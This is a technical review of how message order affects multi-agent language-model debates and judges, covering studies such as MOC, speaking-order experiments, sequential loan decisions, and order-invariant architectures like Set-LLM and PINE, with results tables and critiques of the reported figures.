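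### Joined text as an aggregator

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, express this step as a formula. If an agent receives the replies R₁ to Rₙ, the program combines them into one text:

C = R_π(1) ⊕ R_π(2) ⊕ … ⊕ R_π(n)

Here ⊕ joins two texts end to end, and π is an order for the replies. The agent's own reply is then

f(role instructions ⊕ question ⊕ C),

where f is the language model. The aggregator is ordered concatenation, so the order π is part of its definition. By default, π is the order in which the agents ran.

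Guan and colleagues contrast agents that read messages as text with graph networks, which add up vectors of a fixed size. The sum of ten message vectors is the same size as one vector and does not depend on the order of the messages. Ten replies of 300 words each make a text of 3,000 words, in which the replies still appear in a particular order.

Like joining vectors, joining texts loses no information, provided that the prompt marks where each reply ends. A language model can also read any number of replies up to its length limit, but its output depends on their order. Most language models process text from left to right, so they can use earlier replies when processing later ones, but not the reverse. Position encodings also give the model the position of each token (a word or part of a word) in the text.

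MOC (Multi-Order Communication) deliberately uses the dependence on message order. Suppose agent A writes a plan, B and C each carry out part of it without seeing the other's work, and D combines the results. In most teams, D reads only the results from B and C, the agents directly before it. With MOC, D also reads A's plan, and the prompt lists the most distant sender first, so the plan comes before the results from B and C. If two replies are nearly the same, a small language model merges them, and the merged reply takes the place of the later one.

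MOC raised Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, by 6.77%. In a team of 20 agents, it used 1.25 million input tokens, while the usual scheme used 1.34 million. These gains come from the whole design, so they aren't evidence that listing the most distant sender first is better than another order.

### Shuffling replies and changing who speaks first

Researchers can test in two ways whether order matters in such a team. They can reorder replies that the agents have already written, which tests permutation invariance directly because the messages stay the same. They can also change which agent speaks first, but the agents then write different replies because each one has read different messages.

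Speaking order can change the result even if every agent ignores the order in which its messages are listed. Suppose a strong agent starts with an estimate of 10 and two weak agents start with 0. Each agent reports the average of its own estimate and the mean of the messages it has read. The mean is permutation invariant. The table shows what they report.

| Speaking order | First report | Second report | Third report | Team average |
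|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, weak, weak | 10 | 5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Weak, weak, strong | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

When agents speak in turn, the first reports its estimate before hearing any others, and later agents move their estimates towards it. Architectures that ignore the order of their inputs, such as Set-LLM, therefore can't remove the effect of speaking order.

### The same answers in a different order

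Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed the order of answers that were already written. Ten copies of a model first answer a question independently, then each reads the others' answers and updates its own. The researchers compared the usual fixed order with one that puts the agents whose first answers were correct at the end of the list. The second order requires knowing the correct answers, so it can test the model but is not a method that a team could use.

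The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the nine models and three tasks. The last column shows a simple vote, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is used.

| Model | Task | Fixed order | Correct answers last | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Logic | 41.2 | 64.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Geometry | 25.2 | 48.0 | 28.8 |
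| Qwen2.5 7B | Logic | 70.4 | 81.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Geometry | 65.2 | 89.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Logic | 87.2 | 90.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | Logic | 94.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 |

Moving the correct answers to the end helped small models most. Qwen-Plus gained 4.4 points on geometry but nothing on the logic task.

A random order did no better or worse than the fixed one over 20 repetitions. Even a model that is very sensitive to order would be expected to produce this result, because a random order puts correct answers early as often as late and the effects cancel out. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when individual answers depend on the order.

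Zhang and colleagues also collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to each of three questions. They started with the 40 correct answers and added incorrect ones at the end. After 20 additions, about half of the debate outcomes had changed. In two other versions, they started with the incorrect answers or alternated the two kinds. Accuracy still differed between the three versions when each prompt contained all 80 answers. Later answers had more influence, whether or not they were correct.

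A real team doesn't know which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the answer that agrees most with the others last. This improved accuracy by less than 4 points in all but three cases. Because the method relies on the model's bias towards late answers, it also gives the majority answer extra weight and makes an incorrect majority harder to overturn.

### A majority that depends on where it stands

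Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested 15 language models on a task where order shouldn't matter. The model reads many short texts, each from one of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and reports which class is more common. The texts aren't agents' messages, but a model that counts votes from teammates faces the same problem.

In the main test, 1,100 of 2,000 texts belonged to the larger class. With this margin, a model that misread one text in ten at random would pick the wrong class only about once in a billion tries. Chen and colleagues arranged the same texts in seven patterns, including random order and orders that put the larger class first, last or in the middle.

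The gap between a model's best and worst pattern was at least 40 percentage points, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reached 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and 91 for Gemma 4 26B. Part of this is chance. Each pattern had about 30 runs per model, so a model that guessed at random would show a gap of roughly 25 points across the seven patterns. Two of the 15 models also failed to give a usable answer in about nine runs out of ten, so their gaps mean little. But chance can't explain gaps of 70 to 90 points, and order affected the models in similar ways. They generally did best when the larger class came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle.

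The models' written reasoning suggests why. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned texts from the beginning of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. This shortcut gives the right answer when the larger class comes first, because the first 200 texts all belong to it, but the wrong answer when the larger class comes last.

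It didn't reliably help to tell the model to consider every text, to suggest counting in groups and adding up the counts, or to have the model write its own instructions first. Order still mattered with only 100 texts.

Late answers had more influence in Zhang and colleagues' debates, while early texts had more influence in Chen and colleagues' tests. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. The debating agents had already answered the question and read at most 80 other answers to it, while Chen and colleagues' models had to classify and count up to 2,000 texts. Both groups of models violated permutation invariance, but a designer can't correct both order effects with one rule, such as giving more weight to early messages.

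### Strong agent first or last

Xu and colleagues studied speaking order in teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They used ten pairs drawn from seven models, such as GPT-4o mini (weaker) and Gemini 3 Flash (stronger). The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and each read everything said before its turn. The team's answer was the one most agents gave in the final round.

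The researchers ran every team with the strong agent first and with the strong agent last, on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They measured accuracy and the strong agent's influence. Influence is how often the team chose the strong agent's answer, counting only questions where the two agents disagreed when they answered alone and the team settled on one of their two answers. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten pairs.

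| Benchmark | Influence, strong last | Influence, strong first | Accuracy, strong last | Accuracy, strong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63 | 82 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 54 | 75 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 45 | 81 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 73 | 81 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| All four | 59 | 80 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

In all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. The effect on accuracy was smaller and less regular, with teams more accurate in 30 combinations when the strong agent went first, less accurate in eight and equal in two. The influence figures cover about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point change means that the team switched from one agent's answer to the other's on nearly a tenth of all questions. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points because the strong agent is sometimes wrong too.

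One debate about machine parts shows how the strong agent loses influence. The question was which criterion determines the dimensions of a key, the part that locks a wheel to its shaft. On its own, the strong agent correctly answered that it was the shaft's diameter. In the debate, both weak agents had already chosen the key's thickness, and the strong agent agreed with them in its first turn and never mentioned its own answer.

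Xu and colleagues then told the strong agent to challenge errors in others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence. In the debate about keys, it now kept its answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the second round. Across all the teams with the strong agent last, the instruction raised the strong agent's influence by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6. When the researchers also told the weak agents to be more accommodating, the strong agent's influence rose further, but accuracy was lower than when they instructed only the strong agent. Apparently the weak agents contribute something useful that a team loses if it always defers to its strongest member.

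The experiment didn't include an order with the strong agent between the two weak ones, so the results don't show whether influence declines steadily with position. The comparison also doesn't separate two effects of speaking first, which changes what the other agents write and puts the strong agent's reply at the top of their prompts.

### When the last agent decides

The best position for a strong agent depends on how the team makes its decision. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested all six orders of three small models in a chain where the last model's answer is final. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, with about 8 billion weights each, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion. In one version, each agent saw only the previous agent's reply, and in the other it saw all earlier replies. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and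 GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Order | MMLU, previous reply | MMLU, all replies | GSM8K, previous reply | GSM8K, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama, SmolLM2 | 56 | 49 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 | 48 | 44 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama | 74 | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| SmolLM2, Qwen, Llama | 76 | 76 | 91 | 90 |
| Llama, SmolLM2, Qwen | 78 | 72 | 93 | 96 |
| SmolLM2, Llama, Qwen | 75 | 69 | 95 | 93 |

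The MMLU scores come from 100 randomly chosen questions, so each point is one question and a score of 75 has a standard error of about 4 points. With so few questions, the differences among the four orders that end with Qwen or Llama are mostly too small to interpret. Putting SmolLM2 last lowers scores much more, by at least 18 points in every column. The evaluation notes give no sample size for GSM8K.

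SmolLM2 scored 29% on MMLU when it answered alone without worked examples, so reading the others' replies did help it, but it often failed to keep a correct answer it was given. The strongest models should go last in this chain, whereas Xu and colleagues' teams did better with the strong model first. These results are compatible because the last agent in the chain decides alone, while the strong agent in the debates has only one vote of three and has to persuade at least one teammate.

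### Twenty-four orders for one loan application

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how order affects loan decisions. It uses 5,760 artificial loan applications that cover every combination of values for six features, including income, credit score and age. Four copies of the same model assess each application in turn as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each reads the application and all earlier assessments, and the last one decides.

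Four roles can speak in 4! = 24 orders. The researchers tested all 24 with two Llama models and eight of them with Qwen 2.5 72B. The table shows the lowest and highest approval rates in percent.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest | Highest | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4 | 95.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5 | 93.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 21.5 |

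These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges for the same models, from 67% to above 95% for the 3B model and 14 points for the 70B model. The appendix is the better source because it gives the number of orders behind each range, and the main text also cites the 59-point range a few sentences later. However, the appendix charts show each role's approval rate at each position in the chain, so the lowest figure could be one role's recommendation rather than the chain's final decision.

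With the 70B model, approval rates varied by 21.7 points across speaking orders, so about 1,250 of the 5,760 applicants got a loan under the most lenient order but not under the strictest. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make order effects stronger, but their figures support only part of this. The spread was much smaller for the 70B model than for the 3B model. However, the 70B agents were less independent. They agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of earlier errors, while the 3B agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20%.

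If the 70B agents almost always agree, the final decision is nearly always the first agent's, so the 24 orders reduce to four cases, one for each role that can go first. The first agent sees only the application, so the spread in approval rates across orders should match the spread between the roles when each works alone. But Bajaj and colleagues report that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when they work alone, which is hard to reconcile with near-total agreement among the 70B agents. All three models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

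### Voting in parallel

Bajaj and colleagues report that a second design eliminated the variation between speaking orders. In this design, the four roles assess each application without seeing one another's output. A judge, another copy of the model, then reads all four assessments and decides.

The parallel condition removes the chain, so no role can influence another. But the judge still reads four assessments in some order. The researchers ran only one parallel condition per model and didn't shuffle the assessments, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge is permutation invariant. *When Order Matters* and *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* both cover debates without a judge, but debates with one are common. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, finds that a judge makes the decision in 39.1% of the systems it covers, usually after reading the whole debate. *Literature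 Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) warns that a single judge can add its own positional bias.

The parallel design also made the 3B judge too lenient. The judge approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores and all those with medium or high scores. The sequential chain had at least distinguished between applicants, approving 73% of those with low scores and 88% of those with high scores. Approving almost everyone also shrinks the differences between ethnic and age groups, so this failure could look like a success if only fairness were measured. The 70B judge did better, approving 75% of the low-score applicants and 90% of the high-score ones.

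A program that counts votes avoids the need for a judge, and the order of the votes doesn't affect the count. Bajaj and colleagues didn't test one. But counting ignores the reasons behind the votes and gives every voter equal weight. In Xu and colleagues' teams, the two weak agents are copies of one model and would normally give the same answer, so they would outvote the strong agent whenever they disagreed with it. The vote would then score about 41%, the weak model's own accuracy. The strong model alone reached 62%, and debate reached 66% or 69%, depending on the order.

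Voting compares better with debate when the agents are equally capable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, where all agents were copies of one model, the simple vote and the ordinary debate each won about half of the comparisons. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary debate often does worse than a simple majority vote, although it uses more computation.

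### Is the order information or noise?

Order carries information when one message answers or corrects another. Timestamps and references to earlier messages can supply this information, but ordinary prompts convey it mostly through the order of the text. Xu and colleagues' debates beat the strong model working alone in both speaking orders, so the agents gained something from building on one another's replies.

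A benefit from debate doesn't necessarily come from the order of the messages. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two theories that make different predictions about whether debate helps. In the theory of Choi et al. (2025), each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds its neighbours' answers to the tallies. An agent with a tally of 3 for A and 1 for B gives A a probability of 75%. After it reads one A and two Bs, the tallies are 4 and 3, and the probability of A drops to 57%. Under this rule, debate doesn't improve expected accuracy.

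In the theory of Hu et al. (2025), replies are evidence about a hidden concept that determines the answer, and debate can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions. The replies are independent given the concept, so an agent multiplies the probabilities of the replies it has read. Neither this product nor a vote count depends on the order of the replies, so even the theory in which debate helps doesn't require agents to pay attention to message order.

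Agents may also have little influence on one another during a debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents ended a debate with the answer they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Instructing an agent to oppose its teammate's message produced more disagreement in the text but rarely changed any agent's position. If agents hardly ever change their answers, a vote on their first answers gives nearly the same result as the full debate, and the order of later replies matters little. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding of a large order effect, because their second and third speakers had read other replies before giving their first answer in the debate.

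Most teams have both kinds of order. In the MOC example, D should read A's plan before the results from B and C, because both results depend on it. But B and C worked independently, so their order depends only on which one the program ran first. A designer can keep A's plan first and run D with the other two results in both orders to check whether scheduling affects D's answer.

The equivalent test for a chain of agents is to run the whole team in different speaking orders. Bajaj and colleagues recommend doing this before any such system makes real decisions. Testing every order of four agents takes 24 runs per case, but larger teams have too many orders to test more than a sample.

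## Set-LLM: a language model built to ignore the order of options

Running a team in many speaking orders can reveal that order matters, but it doesn't remove the effect. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the language model itself so that the order in which a prompt lists a set of items can't affect the output. Egressy and Stühmer designed it for multiple-choice questions, where an ordinary model may change its answer when the options swap places. An agent that reads several teammates' replies has a similar problem.

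### Two sources of word order

A language model stores each token as a vector and updates the vectors in a stack of attention layers. In each layer, a token's new vector is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. When agents use this average to combine messages, the result doesn't depend on their order, and it wouldn't depend on word order in a language model either if the model didn't have two further features.

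Position encoding is one reason a language model's output can depend on the order of the options. Some models add a vector to each token that encodes its position. Most recent models use rotary encodings, which make the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them.

The other is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Even without position encodings, the mask makes the output depend on order. Suppose three tokens hold the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and each layer replaces each number with the average of itself and the earlier ones. After one layer, the tokens hold 2, 3.5 and 2.67. If the order is 5, 1, 2, they hold 5, 3 and 2.67. The last token is the same both times, but a second layer turns it into 2.72 in the first order and 3.56 in the second. Without the mask, every token holds 2.67 after one layer, whatever the order.

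A model with neither feature is a bag-of-words model, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input to it. Egressy and Stühmer removed both features from Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion weights, and fine-tuned it on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions. It scored 32%, compared with 55% for the ordinary fine-tuned model and 25% for guessing.

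Removing only one source of order can make the problem worse. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text. They gave it 75 questions, each with its four options in all 24 orders. The unchanged model gave the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions. Making only the positions independent of the listing order lowered this share to 20%, and making only the mask independent lowered it to 27%. Both changes together raised it to 96%.

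### Shared starting positions

Set-LLM removes the position encodings and the causal mask, then restores only the necessary order information. Ordinary text gets consecutive position numbers as usual, but all elements of a set start from the same number.

Suppose a question occupies positions 0 to 5 and the options are Budapest, Paris, Heidelberg and Zurich. If Budapest and Heidelberg take two tokens each, each city's tokens get positions 6 and 7, while Paris and Zurich both get position 6. The text after the options resumes at 12, because the options contain six tokens in total. If Zurich moves to the front of the list, every token keeps its position. The positions therefore encode the order of tokens within "Budapest" but not the order of the cities.

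### Two opinions about two cities

Shared positions are not enough if all tokens in the prompt can attend to one another. Egressy and Stühmer give the example of two people, one who thinks that Paris is great and London is awful, and one who thinks the reverse. Each prompt lists one person's two opinions as a set.

In both prompts, "Paris" and "London" have position 8, and "great" and "awful" have position 10. The model therefore receives the same four words at the same positions, with nothing to show which verdict belongs to which city, so it must give both people the same answer. A receiver that separately adds up message contents and time stamps fails in the same way.

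Set-LLM solves this with a second kind of mask, which lets a token attend to its own element and to all the text outside the set, but not to other elements of the same set. In the first prompt, "great" can attend to "Paris" but not to "London", so its vector differs from the vector for "great" in the second prompt.

Adding the mask to shared positions raised Gemma 2B's scores on the four benchmarks by 2.6 to 6.5 points.

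Egressy and Stühmer call Set-LLM the first permutation-invariant model of its type. But McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, had already combined shared positions with blocked attention between options. They kept the causal mask for the rest of the text and applied the method to already trained models without fine-tuning. On MMLU, Llama 2 models were then at least as accurate as they typically were across the 24 possible orders, while Llama 3 was only as accurate as in its worst order. One likely reason is that the models had not been trained on such inputs. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning with the new format significantly improved accuracy.

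### Why the answer can't depend on the order

Egressy and Stühmer prove that each attention layer in Set-LLM is equivariant. Let X be a table with one row per token, and let P be the operation that reorders the rows when elements of a set change places. The proof has five steps:

1. Every token keeps its position number when its element moves, so the new input is PX, the same rows in a new order.
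2. The raw attention score of two tokens depends only on their vectors. The table of scores Z therefore becomes PZPᵀ, which has the same entries with its rows and columns reordered.
3. The mask M blocks two tokens if they belong to different elements of the same set. Moving whole elements doesn't change which tokens these are, so M becomes PMPᵀ.
4. Each token therefore takes its average over the same tokens with the same weights, and the table of weights A becomes PAPᵀ.
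5. With W as the layer's value weights, the output is PAPᵀ × PX × W = P × AXW, because PᵀP cancels out. This is the old output in the new order.

Stacking the layers preserves equivariance. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, which lies outside the set and doesn't move when the options are reordered. The probabilities for that word are therefore the same for every order of the options, and the same argument applies to the words that follow.

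The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Reordering the options changes the order of such additions, and the rounding differences grow from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but needed 32-bit numbers in the tests, which makes each run slower. With 32-bit numbers, they found no inconsistencies.

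Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in LLaVA with shared positions and blocked attention. The model gave the same answer in all 24 orders for 93% of the questions with 16-bit numbers and for 100% with 32-bit numbers. They also reached 100% with 16-bit numbers by always doing the attention calculations in an order determined by the options' content. The unchanged model stayed at 48% with either precision.

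### Five models and four benchmarks

Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models: Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the adapted and ordinary versions of each model on about 10,000 general instructions and then on one benchmark at a time. The benchmarks were PIQA (everyday physical tasks), ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, and SIQA (social situations).

The researchers ran the ordinary models on every order of the options and report the average accuracy and the worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order. They also took a majority vote over all orders, which is invariant but needs 24 runs for a question with four options. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models.

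| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst case | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | PIQA | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2B | ARC-Challenge | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 2B | CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 2B | SIQA | 74.3 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PIQA | 86.9 | 81.7 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
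| Llama 3.2 3B | CommonsenseQA | 81.3 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SIQA | 77.5 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 80.3 |

Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's worst case in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of them and the majority vote in 16, using a single run per question. One exception to both was Gemma 7B on CommonsenseQA, where Set-LLM scored 84.9%, the ordinary model averaged 85.5%, and the vote scored 85.8%. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, which can be ordered 120 ways. The researchers tested only 24 of these orders, so the ordinary models' true worst case is probably lower.

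Most of Set-LLM's leads over the vote are only one or two points, and each comes from a single training run. The largest lead, Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, depends on the extra instruction training. Without it, Set-LLM scored 57.8%, below the vote's 58.9%. Set-LLM needs this training more than an ordinary model does because its tokens can attend to later words in the prompt, which the original model did not allow.

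A vote over rotations of the list takes only four runs for four options, but it isn't permutation-invariant. With three options, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while those of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC. The two sets have no order in common, so the votes can differ.

The models all date from 2024 and have at most about 8 billion weights, so these results don't show how much accuracy a current large model would gain or lose.

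### PINE: attention in both directions

Set-LLM blocks attention between the elements of a set. PINE, the method in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), instead allows it in both directions, so tokens in different documents can attend to each other. It keeps the causal mask within each document and works on trained models without further training.

PINE also assigns new positions. When document 1 attends to the others, PINE places document 1 last and orders the others by how strongly document 1 attends to them without position encodings, with the strongest closest to it. If document 1 attends more strongly to document 2 than to document 3, the order is 3, 2, 1. Each document gets its own order, which doesn't depend on the order in the prompt.

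Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two responses. On the reasoning questions, Llama 3 70B scored 87.8% when the better response came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it scored 87.6% in either order. They report a gain of 8.7 points over the ordinary model, which scored 78.9% when the responses were shuffled. But a random order puts the better response first about half the time, so the shuffled score should be close to 84%, the average of the two positions. PINE's gain over that average is 3.6 points. For Llama 3 8B, the reported gain is 8.1 points, but the gain over the average is almost zero.

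The same experiments show that a judge performs worse without attention between the responses. Llama 3 8B scored 56.5% with shared positions and blocked attention, a structure close to Set-LLM's but without its training. The ordinary model scored 65.3% with shuffled responses, and PINE scored 73.4%.

PINE's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about twice as long as the ordinary model with two responses and about eight times as long with 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code. With 20 documents, its accuracy in finding an answer was also 2 points below the ordinary model's average.

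### Learning from the unchanged model

Cheng and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, to recover the accuracy lost by changing the model's structure. The teacher is the unchanged model, which reads each question once in its original order and assigns a probability to every option. The student is the same model with shared positions and a new mask. Training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the student's attention layers, until the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's. It uses about 1,600 questions, and the training objective doesn't use the correct answers.

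The teacher's own answers depend on order. The student can copy its preferences but not this dependence, because its structure hides the order.

They tested three small vision-language models in eight settings, covering reordered options, images and worked examples, and a swap of the image and the question. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in every order, averaged over the eight settings. For the majority vote, this is its accuracy.

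| Model | Unchanged | Majority vote | New structure, fine-tuned | New structure, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 44.3 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.6 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 58.9 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the structure. Before any training, the structure raised this measure from 53.3% to 62.5%, averaged over the three models, and distillation added another 3.1 points. Average accuracy across orders hardly changed with the structure alone and rose by 2.8 points with distillation. The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear, because fine-tuning used a different objective and updated all of the language model's weights.

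Blocking attention did the most harm when the two parts of the input belonged together. When Cheng and colleagues treated an image and the question about it as a set of two, blocking attention between them lowered average accuracy by 15.9 points. Allowing attention in both directions recovered 10.7 of those points.

### From answer options to agents' messages

Set-LLM's input format suits a debate in several rounds because a prompt can contain more than one set, and the mask blocks attention only between elements of the same set. The first-round replies could form one set and the second-round replies another, so that the order within each round would have no effect while the order of the rounds would remain. In a team like those of Guan and colleagues, where B and C each carry out part of A's plan, the plan could stay ordinary text and the two results could form a set.

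Each message would have to include its sender's name. Headings such as "Reply 1" and "Reply 2", numbered by place in the list, would reveal the order again. Egressy and Stühmer removed the option numbers from SIQA for this reason.

Long replies raise a problem that short options don't. Ten replies of 400 tokens would all share the same 400 positions. In Set-LLM, the text after them would start 4,000 positions after the replies begin, so even the last word of each reply would be 3,600 positions away from it. Cheng and colleagues avoid this gap by resuming the count right after the longest element. Neither group tested sets of long replies.

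Replies that quote or refer to each other are harder for Set-LLM to handle. If one reply says "the second step of Ann's proof is wrong", Set-LLM processes that sentence without access to Ann's proof. The model can still compare the two, because the text after the replies and the answer it writes can attend to both, but it can't build the comparison into the vectors for the replies themselves. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, describes the same tradeoff for models that choose among listed actions. For Qwen3 1.7B, blocking attention between the actions cut the share of choices that changed with the order from 18.2% to 1.2% and raised accuracy by 3 points. Ordinary attention still did better on some questions with many candidates.

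No published study appears to have put an order-invariant language model into a team of agents. The closest test is in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A judge, Llama 3.2 3B, read four agents' answers to an MMLU question, selected one and gave a final answer. When the researchers blocked attention from each answer to the earlier ones, the judge's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points in three of four settings and fell by 6.5 points in the fourth. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 153 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points.

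The judge's selections changed much more. With blocked attention, it selected the same agent's answer as before in only 22% to 32% of cases, compared with 25% for random selection. Accuracy can still hold up if several agents are right or if the judge works out the answer itself, but a team that uses the judge to decide which agent to trust would get very different results. The answers kept their ordinary positions and the judge had no training with the new mask, so the experiment shows the effect of isolating messages, not of making the judge invariant.

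All these methods need access to the model's internals, which many commercial models don't offer. A program can instead sort the replies by their text before it builds the prompt. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *DeciForm* that sorting the options this way also eliminated every order-related change in their tests, although isolating the options gave more accurate predictions. Sorting doesn't remove a model's preference for certain places in the list. A reply that begins with "A" would nearly always come first and get whatever advantage or disadvantage comes with that place.
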